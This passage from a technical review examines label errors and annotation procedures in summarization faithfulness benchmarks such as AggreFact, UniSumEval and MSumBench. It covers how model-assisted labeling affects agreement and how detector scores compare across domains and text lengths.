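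The tasks also differ in difficulty. A SummEdits annotator judges a small change to a summary they have already checked, while a TofuEval annotator has to search a long transcript to check each statement. The three highest values in the table come from labels that researchers revised or filtered in ways that reduce disagreement. SummEval's experts reviewed their largest disagreements, Gao and Wan dropped any score that differed from two matching ones, and Laban and colleagues removed borderline cases from SummEdits.

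Even high agreement doesn't show that labels are correct. If three annotators all overlook the same wrong date, they agree perfectly.

### Errors that GPT-4 found in AggreFact

In 2023, Laban and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 detects unfaithful summaries, using the AggreFact summaries written by newer models. Of the summaries that the benchmark labels faithful, GPT-4 called 101 unfaithful. An annotator read GPT-4's explanation for each one and checked whether it described a real error.

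GPT-4's explanation was correct or partly correct in 80 of the 101 cases. "Partly correct" means that GPT-4 identified at least one real error but also said something wrong or irrelevant, so the benchmark's label is wrong in these cases too. The paper gives the share of wrong labels as at least 6% in its analysis and more than 7% in its introduction. The higher figure fits if GPT-4 judged only the test half of the data, because 80 of 1,117 summaries is 7.2%.

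The true share of wrong labels could be considerably higher, because the audit covered only one kind of disagreement. It left out summaries that the benchmark labels unfaithful but GPT-4 accepted, some of which may be faithful. It also couldn't find errors that both GPT-4 and the original annotators missed. On the other hand, the annotator read GPT-4's argument before deciding, and may have been persuaded to count some doubtful cases as errors.

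Laban and colleagues created SummEdits instead of repairing AggreFact. Checking only the disagreements would correct some labels and leave the rest unverified, while re-annotating everything would be expensive and might not produce better labels.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right, instead of applying the strict rule. Testing this directly would require human labels for every sentence, which most benchmarks lack, so the researchers used five open-weight models as judges (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3).

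Each model classified every sentence of a summary as faithful or unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues then combined these results by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. They calculated which correlated better with the benchmark's label for the whole summary.

They used four benchmarks and excluded texts of only one sentence:

- **AggreFact-CNN:** 1,017 CNN/DM summaries by newer models
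- **AggreFact-Other:** 644 texts from the rest of LLM-AggreFact
- **DiverSumm:** 563 summaries, most of them of long documents
- **HaluEval:** 10,000 human-written CNN/DM summaries and 10,000 false versions that ChatGPT wrote

The table shows the correlation for the minimum, followed by the correlation for the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
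| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean matched the labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. On AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations differ by at most about 0.02, less than the margins of error of 0.07 to 0.10.

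### The manual review

Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual wrong labels. They picked texts that the benchmark labels faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. One of the researchers then checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" texts that all five judges flagged | Texts reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
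|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

One SummEval summary, for example, says Barcelona is six points ahead, but the article reports that the manager is six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors are debatable. At least three of the five in DiverSumm are leftover text such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which an annotator could reasonably ignore.

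The review found few wrong labels in AggreFact-CNN, but it had a strict requirement that all five judges agree. When a reviewer labeled every sentence in 25 random AggreFact-CNN summaries, 28% of the summaries contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences. The judges found both kinds in only 14% of summaries across the whole set, so they probably missed subtle errors.

### Claims within TofuEval's sentences

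An annotator might accept a sentence with one wrong detail, just as they might accept a summary with one wrong sentence. To test this, Zhang and colleagues split the sentences of TofuEval and MSumBench, a 2025 benchmark, into single claims. The same five models judged each claim, and the researchers compared the minimum and mean of each sentence's verdicts with its human label.

The mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for every judge on both benchmarks. On TofuEval, using the mean raised the correlation with the human labels by 0.11 to 0.16, for example from 0.34 to 0.47 for Qwen3-32B.

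All five judges also rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that annotators had accepted. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four. One sentence states that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, but the transcript contains only a recommendation to approve the terms. On MSumBench, they confirmed an error in five of ten sentences. Even professional linguists therefore miss or forgive some errors, but ten sentences per benchmark are too few to estimate how many.

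### How strong the evidence for averaging is

The main objection to the minimum is that it is very sensitive to judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 12% of faithful sentences, the minimum rejects about 32% of completely faithful three-sentence summaries (1 − 0.88³). The mean usually falls only from 1 to 0.67 in these cases. A noisy judge can therefore make the mean look better than the minimum even if every annotator follows the strict rule.

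The test also has little room for noise. With a perfect judge and strict annotators, the minimum has a correlation of 1 with the labels. If a summary has M sentences and each is faithful with probability p, the correlation for the mean is:

r = √[M × pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)]

For three sentences and p = 0.9, this is already 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues reply by calculating what share of sentences a judge could get wrong before the mean would outperform the minimum under strict annotation. The threshold is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the minimum should do better at any error rate below 50%. They then compared the judges with human labels for 25 texts from each benchmark. The judges were wrong on 12% to 16% of sentences from AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% from AggreFact-Other, which is below the threshold in every case.

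This reply is only partly convincing. The paper states that the confidence intervals also lie below the thresholds, but in its detailed results for AggreFact-CNN, the upper limits for the five judges are 22% to 26%, all above the 17.5% threshold. The calculation also assumes that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often, but the judges were prompted to reject a sentence when in doubt, which can cause extra false alarms, and these hurt the minimum most.

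Zhang and colleagues use a simulation to answer the objection about small gaps. Even with a perfect judge, the mean leads by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels come from averaging, and the gap on DiverSumm is zero when 40% do. A small gap therefore doesn't show that annotators were strict, and with imperfect judges it doesn't show that they averaged either.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results have problems of their own. Only 17 of the texts in AggreFact-Other come from TofuEval and XSum, and most of the rest are answers to questions. Its texts also split badly into sentences, and the reviewer marked 54% of the sampled pieces as unclear or as fragments. For two of the judges, the labels matched the maximum sentence score better than the mean, which would imply that one good sentence is enough to make a text faithful. This is more likely to be noise from the fragments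 than a rule the annotators followed.

HaluEval labels all human-written summaries as faithful and all ChatGPT versions as unfaithful, without using annotators. Some of these labels are wrong because CNN/DM's human-written summaries often contain unsupported links and teasers, but these errors aren't evidence of how people judge faithfulness.

SummEval supplies 399 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN. For the rest, researchers converted annotations of words, spans or sentences into labels for whole summaries. If one of these summaries is wrongly labeled "faithful", annotators probably missed the error, or too few of them noticed it. The study is therefore good evidence that "faithful" summaries can contain errors, but weaker evidence that averaging is the cause.

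A stricter detector scores lower regardless of the cause. As Zhang and colleagues point out, ranking detectors by agreement with such labels can place a detector that does not flag small errors above one that does.

### Labels that people reviewed with help from models

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked labels in two benchmarks. One was SummEval, with 1,600 summaries. The other was QAGS-C, the CNN/DM part of Wang'20, with 235. Their procedure, published in May 2026, worked as follows:

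1. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the article and the summary, gave a reason for their verdict, and quoted the first unsupported words they found.
2. The researchers collected the cases in which the two models and the benchmark's label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.
3. Two of the paper's authors judged each case separately. They could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations.
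4. They discussed the cases on which they disagreed. If they still disagreed, a majority vote decided, with one vote each for the two people, the two models and the original label.

The two adjudicators initially agreed on 87.8% of the 41 QAGS-C cases they reviewed and 83% of the 100 SummEval cases. According to the paper's counts, they changed 22 of the QAGS-C labels, about 9% of all labels in that dataset, and 78 of the SummEval labels.

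Relabeling changed 56 SummEval summaries from faithful to unfaithful and 22 from unfaithful to faithful. The 22 fit what one would expect from the rule for this version of SummEval, which labels a summary unfaithful if even one expert takes off a point.

The new labels raised both models' scores. On QAGS-C, plain accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini and from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini. For SummEval, the paper estimates gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points, supposedly by assuming that the 142 unreviewed cases would follow the same pattern as the 100 reviewed ones. But under that assumption, the paper's counts would imply gains of about 6 and 11 points.

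GPT-5 Mini leads Gemini by 1.8 points on SummEval with the original labels, but changing the labels of only the 100 reviewed cases would put Gemini slightly ahead.

These gains probably overstate the models' real accuracy. The researchers treated a label as correct whenever both models agreed with it, so an error that the models and the original annotators all missed still counts in the models' favor. The models also supplied the arguments that the adjudicators read, and the models' votes counted when the adjudicators disagreed. In those cases, the original label was automatically overturned if both models opposed it.

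### Does a model's verdict correct annotators or sway them?

The adjudicators sided with GPT-5 Mini in only one of the 12 cases where it alone disagreed with the QAGS-C label, so they were not simply accepting the models' judgments. When both models found an error in a summary labeled faithful, the adjudicators agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases across the two benchmarks. When both models accepted a summary labeled unfaithful, the adjudicators agreed in 27 of 40 cases.

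This difference could reflect real corrections. When a model reports an error, it can quote the words in question for a person to check against the article. There is no such quote to check when a model finds no error, so Laban and colleagues recommend a manual check then. The difference could also arise if a specific objection makes people read a summary more strictly.

UniSumEval offers more evidence. Lee and colleagues measured agreement among crowd workers with three levels of help:

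| What annotators saw | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Highlighted source sentences | 0.28 |
| Highlights and the model's verdict | 0.55 |
| Highlights, verdict and the model's reasoning | 0.63 |

The improvement in agreement is large, but it can't show whether the labels became more accurate. If every annotator copied the model, they would agree perfectly even if the model were often wrong. It is misleading to compare UniSumEval's agreement of 0.65 on meetings with the 0.40 among TofuEval's linguists, as Lee and colleagues do, because the linguists did not all see the same suggested answer.

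Lee and colleagues argue that their annotators did not follow the model blindly, because they rejected 19.3% of the errors it flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it did not flag. These corrections make up only 4% of all judgments. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and the model, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.75, higher than the annotators' average agreement with one another (0.60). This could be because the annotators anchored on the model's labels or because the model is more accurate than a typical crowd worker.

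The researchers also included test questions with known answers in 20% of the tasks, sometimes with a deliberately wrong verdict from the "model". The test questions used random sentences that were obviously unrelated to the source, so they can identify workers who don't read at all, but not workers who trust the model on subtle points.

A better test would have annotators judge each summary before and after seeing the model's verdict, and would include some plausible but wrong verdicts. Comparing both sets of answers with labels from experts who saw no verdict would show how often the verdicts led annotators to correct a mistake and how often they led them to make one. Until someone does this, labels made with a model's help are a questionable basis for testing that model or similar ones.

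### What a score means when labels are often wrong

If the labels are wrong about 7% of summaries, a perfect detector would score 93%. A detector that is also wrong about 7% of summaries, with mistakes independent of those in the labels, would disagree with the labels on about 13% of summaries (2 × 0.07 × 0.93). Its measured accuracy would be 87%, although its real accuracy is 93%. The label would be wrong in half of the disagreements.

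With balanced accuracy, the kind of wrong label also matters. Take a benchmark of 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are really unfaithful:

| Wrong labels | Balanced accuracy of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| Annotators accept 30 unfaithful summaries | 98.4% |
| Annotators reject 30 faithful summaries | 88.5% |

Both benchmarks have 3% wrong labels, but wrongly rejected summaries lower a perfect detector's score by seven times as many points as wrongly accepted ones, because they make up 30 of only 130 summaries labeled unfaithful. The 2023 audit of AggreFact looked only for wrongly accepted summaries, so it missed the errors that lower scores most when a benchmark's summaries are mostly faithful.

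In practice, detectors and annotators may make the same mistakes, especially if the detector learned from human labels. A detector that missed the same 30 errors as the annotators in the first row of the table would score 100%, a higher score than a perfect detector would get.

Once a detector's errors are as rare as the labels' errors, a higher score mainly shows that it agrees more with the annotators, and it may not be more accurate. Current detectors may already be close to this point on some benchmarks. Gemini's verdicts differed from 29 of the original QAGS-C labels, and the adjudicators agreed with Gemini in 21 of those cases. Even if its arguments swayed them in several, many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark. To find out which of two detectors this accurate is better, researchers would need people to judge the summaries on which the detectors disagree, without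 seeing either verdict.

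## Tracing a difference in scores to one property

In 2023, Laban and colleagues ran the same detectors on AggreFact, DialSummEval and SummEdits. The table gives the balanced accuracy (%) of two detectors and the main differences between the benchmarks. The AggreFact scores cover only summaries by the newest models, but the length is for the whole benchmark.

| | AggreFact | DialSummEval | SummEdits |
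|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 68.4 | 82.4 |
| QAFactEval | 73.9 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Domain | News | Everyday chat | Ten domains |
| Mean source length (words) | 496 | 130 | 705 |
| Original labels | Several kinds | 1 to 5 | Yes or no, borderline cases removed |
| Writers of the summaries | Models such as BART | People and a range of systems | People or ChatGPT, with edits by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Source of the errors | Natural | Natural | Edits |

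GPT-4 and QAFactEval are level on AggreFact, but GPT-4 leads by 4 points on DialSummEval and by almost 17 on SummEdits. Three scores per detector aren't enough to identify the cause, because at least five properties of the benchmarks change at once. QAFactEval may do worse on SummEdits than on AggreFact because of the unfamiliar domains, the longer sources, the edited errors or any mixture of these.

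Comparing scores within one domain slightly narrows the possible causes of a difference. The news part of SummEdits can be compared with AggreFact, and its SAMSum part with DialSummEval, which also takes its source texts from SAMSum chats.

| Detector | News: AggreFact | News: SummEdits | Chats: DialSummEval | Chats: SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
| QAFactEval | 73.9 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
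| SummaC | 71.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 54.7 |

QAFactEval scores 8 to 10 points lower on chats than on news, but within a domain its scores differ by less than two points between benchmarks. Domain therefore probably explains much of its low overall score on SummEdits. GPT-4 shows nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 10 to 15 points higher on SummEdits than on the other two benchmarks within the same domain. SummaC loses points both on chats and on SummEdits, so SummEdits is not simply easier or harder than the other two. The comparison can't separate the effect of the edited errors from the effects of different summarizers, labels and annotators.

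### Keeping the procedure the same

To isolate the effect of one property, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same, including how people label the summaries. In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tried this with news, US bills and biomedical articles. They sampled 50 texts per domain, all under 4,096 tokens, and had GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL summarize them with the same prompt. Two experts per domain then marked the unfaithful sentences.

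News summaries had the most errors, perhaps because the models' training data included more about the news and the models added information from it. QAFactEval's correlation with the human labels was 0.58 on news, 0.27 on bills and 0.09 on biomedical articles. The drop from news to bills matches QAFactEval's results on SummEdits, which makes it more likely that the difference in domain caused the drop. The biomedical figure is less reliable because those summaries contained few errors.

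Even here, the annotators changed with the domain. Linguists judged the news, attorneys judged the bills, and doctors judged the biomedical articles. This is hard to avoid, because annotators who judged all three domains would lack the expertise for some of them.

### UniSumEval

Lee and colleagues applied one procedure to a wider range of texts. UniSumEval has 25 texts from each of nine domains, and nine models summarized every text, producing 2,025 summaries. Three crowd workers judged each of the 8,133 sentences. A domain counts as short if its texts average under 900 words.

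The table groups the agreement on faithfulness (Krippendorff's alpha) by length and type of text. Each group's figure is the average of its domains.

| | Not dialogue | Dialogue | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.71 (news 0.63, lifestyle 0.78) | 0.72 (bookings 0.66, daily life 0.78) | 0.71 |
| Long | 0.46 (reports 0.49, medical literature 0.42, science fiction 0.48) | 0.54 (interviews 0.43, meetings 0.65) | 0.49 |

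Among short texts, dialogue makes almost no difference to agreement. Long texts have much lower agreement in both columns. The higher figure for long dialogues comes entirely from the meetings, which average 978 words and barely count as long by this definition. Agreement on the meetings is close to agreement on news articles, which average 674 words.

Without the split by length, dialogue would look easier to annotate than other text (0.63 versus 0.56). Part of the gap exists because three of the five non-dialogue domains are long, compared with two of the four dialogue domains.

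The table still doesn't prove that length lowers agreement, because each domain belongs to only one length class. UniSumEval has no group of short government reports or long daily conversations. Government reports and medical articles are also technical, which could lower agreement too. Nor does agreement fall steadily with length, since it is lower for medical articles of about 3,200 words than for reports of about 6,300.

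The choice of texts also complicates comparisons. Lee and colleagues sampled 200 texts per domain and kept only those for which Claude 2.1 found an error in at least one of the nine summaries. They drew the 25 texts per domain from the two thirds or so that qualified (1,199 of 1,800). This filtering raises the error rate, possibly by more in some domains than in others.

Annotators also saw Claude 2.1's verdict on each sentence, which greatly increased their agreement. If the verdicts increased agreement more for short texts than for long ones, they could explain part of the gap.

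### Results by length and type of text

These are UniSumEval's results for summarizers and detectors from 2024. The first two rows show the percentage of faithful sentences, and the others show each detector's correlation with the human scores, averaged over the domains in each group. G-Eval+ prompts GPT-4-Turbo to judge every sentence.

| | Short, not dialogue | Short dialogue | Long, not dialogue | Long dialogue |
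|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine summarizers, average | 92.1 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as summarizer | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| G-Eval+ | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| AlignScore | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| QAFactEval | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Summaries of long dialogues were the least faithful, while summaries of other long texts were slightly more faithful than those of short texts. An average over all long texts would hide this difference. Annotators may also have missed more errors in the summaries of long texts, which would make those summaries look more faithful than they were.

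Claude 2.1 had the highest overall share of faithful sentences, at 97.4%, just ahead of GPT-4-Turbo at 96.8%. This lead is doubtful because annotators saw Claude 2.1's verdicts on its own summaries.

MiniCheck and QAFactEval had almost no correlation with the human scores on long texts. Noisier labels can explain only a small part of this. If the human score is treated as an average of three annotators' scores, a fall in agreement from 0.71 to 0.49 should lower a detector's correlation by roughly 8%. Between short and long texts, G-Eval+'s correlation fell by 13% and MiniCheck's by 88%. The comparison may also favor G-Eval+, since the annotators had seen another LLM's verdicts.

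In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced details such as places, times and phone numbers in the 25 booking conversations with numbered labels, about eight per conversation, and changed nothing else. Six models summarized both versions, and all six were less faithful on the redacted one, by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points, because they filled in some of the missing details. With only 25 texts, a drop of one or two points for a single model could be chance, but domain and length can't explain it.

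### MSumBench

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* introduced MSumBench in 2025, partly to reduce annotators' dependence on a single model's judgment. For each summary sentence, Llama-3.1-70B is used in three roles: to argue that the sentence is faithful, to argue that it is not, and to weigh the arguments and suggest a label. Annotators see all three outputs, with references to numbered source sentences.

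The benchmark covers six of UniSumEval's domains, with 25 texts each. GPT-4o translated every text into Chinese, and bilingual reviewers corrected the sentences that a second model had flagged. Because the English and Chinese versions have the same content, differences between the languages can't come from the choice of texts. Eight models wrote 1,200 English summaries, and seven of them wrote 1,050 Chinese ones.

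All six LLMs were less faithful in Chinese than in English, by 6 to 8 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in both languages, with 89.4% of its sentences faithful in English and 82.7% in Chinese. The drop varied by domain. The average across the six LLMs fell from about 77% to 65% on meetings but stayed at about 82% on medical literature.

Annotators judged the Chinese summaries in English translation. Native speakers checked these translations, but any remaining mistake could look like a summarizer's error or hide one. The sources were also translations, so the results may differ for texts originally written in Chinese.

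The next table compares the six domains that UniSumEval and MSumBench share, with UniSumEval's figure first. Source lengths and MiniCheck's results are for English, while MSumBench's agreement covers both languages.

| Domain | Mean source length (words) | Agreement | MiniCheck's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 252 / 243 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| News | 674 / 504 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.59 |
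| Meetings | 978 / 547 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.41 |
| Interviews | 1,635 / 1,109 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.42 |
| Medical literature | 3,220 / 2,360 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.13 / 0.75 |
| Reports | 6,264 / 3,401 | 0.49 / 0.64 | −0.02 / 0.56 |

In UniSumEval, agreement averages 0.65 for the three domains with the shortest texts and 0.45 for the three with the longest. In MSumBench, it averages 0.58 for both groups. Long sources therefore do not always lead to low agreement. MSumBench's references to numbered sentences may have saved annotators much of the searching, though its long texts are also shorter than UniSumEval's.

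MiniCheck's near-failure on long texts in UniSumEval doesn't recur in MSumBench either. One likely reason is that MSumBench includes mT5, an older model for which only 12% of the sentences in English summaries are faithful. A detector can get a fairly high correlation just by recognizing mT5's bad summaries. UniSumEval has no summarizer this weak, so detectors there had to distinguish among much better summaries.

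Comparing summarizers across the two benchmarks is just as risky. On the six shared domains, about 96% of GPT-4-Turbo's sentences were faithful in UniSumEval, compared with 86% of the newer GPT-4o's sentences in MSumBench. Most of this gap could come from different texts and stricter labels, since the score for BART, which is in both benchmarks, also fell from 85.5% to 77.6%.

### Did the debate improve the labels?

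Two postgraduate specialists rechecked 624 sentences from each benchmark to compare the quality of the labels. The original labels had a balanced accuracy of 80.1% in UniSumEval and 92.8% in MSumBench, measured against the specialists' judgments. This suggests that UniSumEval has many wrong labels, but the debate may not account for all of the improvement, because the texts and summarizers also changed.

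The recheck also found that 95.3% of UniSumEval's wrong labels matched the model's verdict. The paper concludes that annotators blindly accepted most of these verdicts. However, annotators agreed with the verdict in about 96% of all judgments, so one would expect a similar rate among the wrong labels anyway. A more useful figure would be the share of the model's wrong verdicts that annotators corrected.

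### Language models as evaluators in MSumBench

Four LLMs also served as detectors. Qwen-2.5-72B's scores correlated most strongly with the human faithfulness scores, at 0.67 in English and 0.59 in Chinese. GPT-4o reached 0.61 and 0.52, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.60 and 0.54, and Llama-3.1-70B 0.55 and 0.41. Annotators had read arguments supplied by Llama, so the fact that it had the lowest correlations is mild evidence that the annotators did not simply copy it.

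Models that wrote better summaries also tended to be better evaluators, with a correlation of 0.71. This figure combines faithfulness with how complete and concise the summaries were, and it is based on only eight points (four models in two languages). The models were generally worse at both tasks in Chinese, so the language difference could explain part of the correlation.

The researchers also compared the scores each model gave its own summaries with the scores the other models gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the others did, and Llama-3.1-70B rated its own lower. A benchmark that uses one LLM as its detector can therefore favor or penalize that model's summaries.

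### Benchmarks from 2026

Some recent studies still combine data from different annotation procedures. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares automatic measures on seven datasets from five domains. Experts labeled some of the summaries and crowd workers labeled others, so comparing its datasets has the same problem as the 2023 comparison.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) uses the same procedure for several languages and two tasks, question answering and dialogue summarization. A program inserts errors into correct texts, and people validate the results. The languages are easier to compare than the tasks because each task has its own source dataset.

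*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* uses the same 1-to-5 ratings for human-written summaries and those of five current LLMs on five datasets. The datasets differ in several ways, but the human and LLM summaries cover the same sources. The human summaries scored higher for faithfulness on average.

The same study also ran a comparison that changed only what claims were checked against. On one dataset, SciNews, human summaries scored below the LLM average when automatic methods checked claims against the source alone. Their scores recovered when the methods could also use outside knowledge, apparently because the human writers had added correct background information that was not in the source.

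*LongNovel* comes closest to a controlled comparison of source lengths because it uses the same eight error types at all four lengths, but its summaries also get longer with the source. A stricter test would keep each summary unchanged and add chapters to the source that neither support nor contradict the summary. The correct label would then stay the same, and only the amount of text to search would grow.
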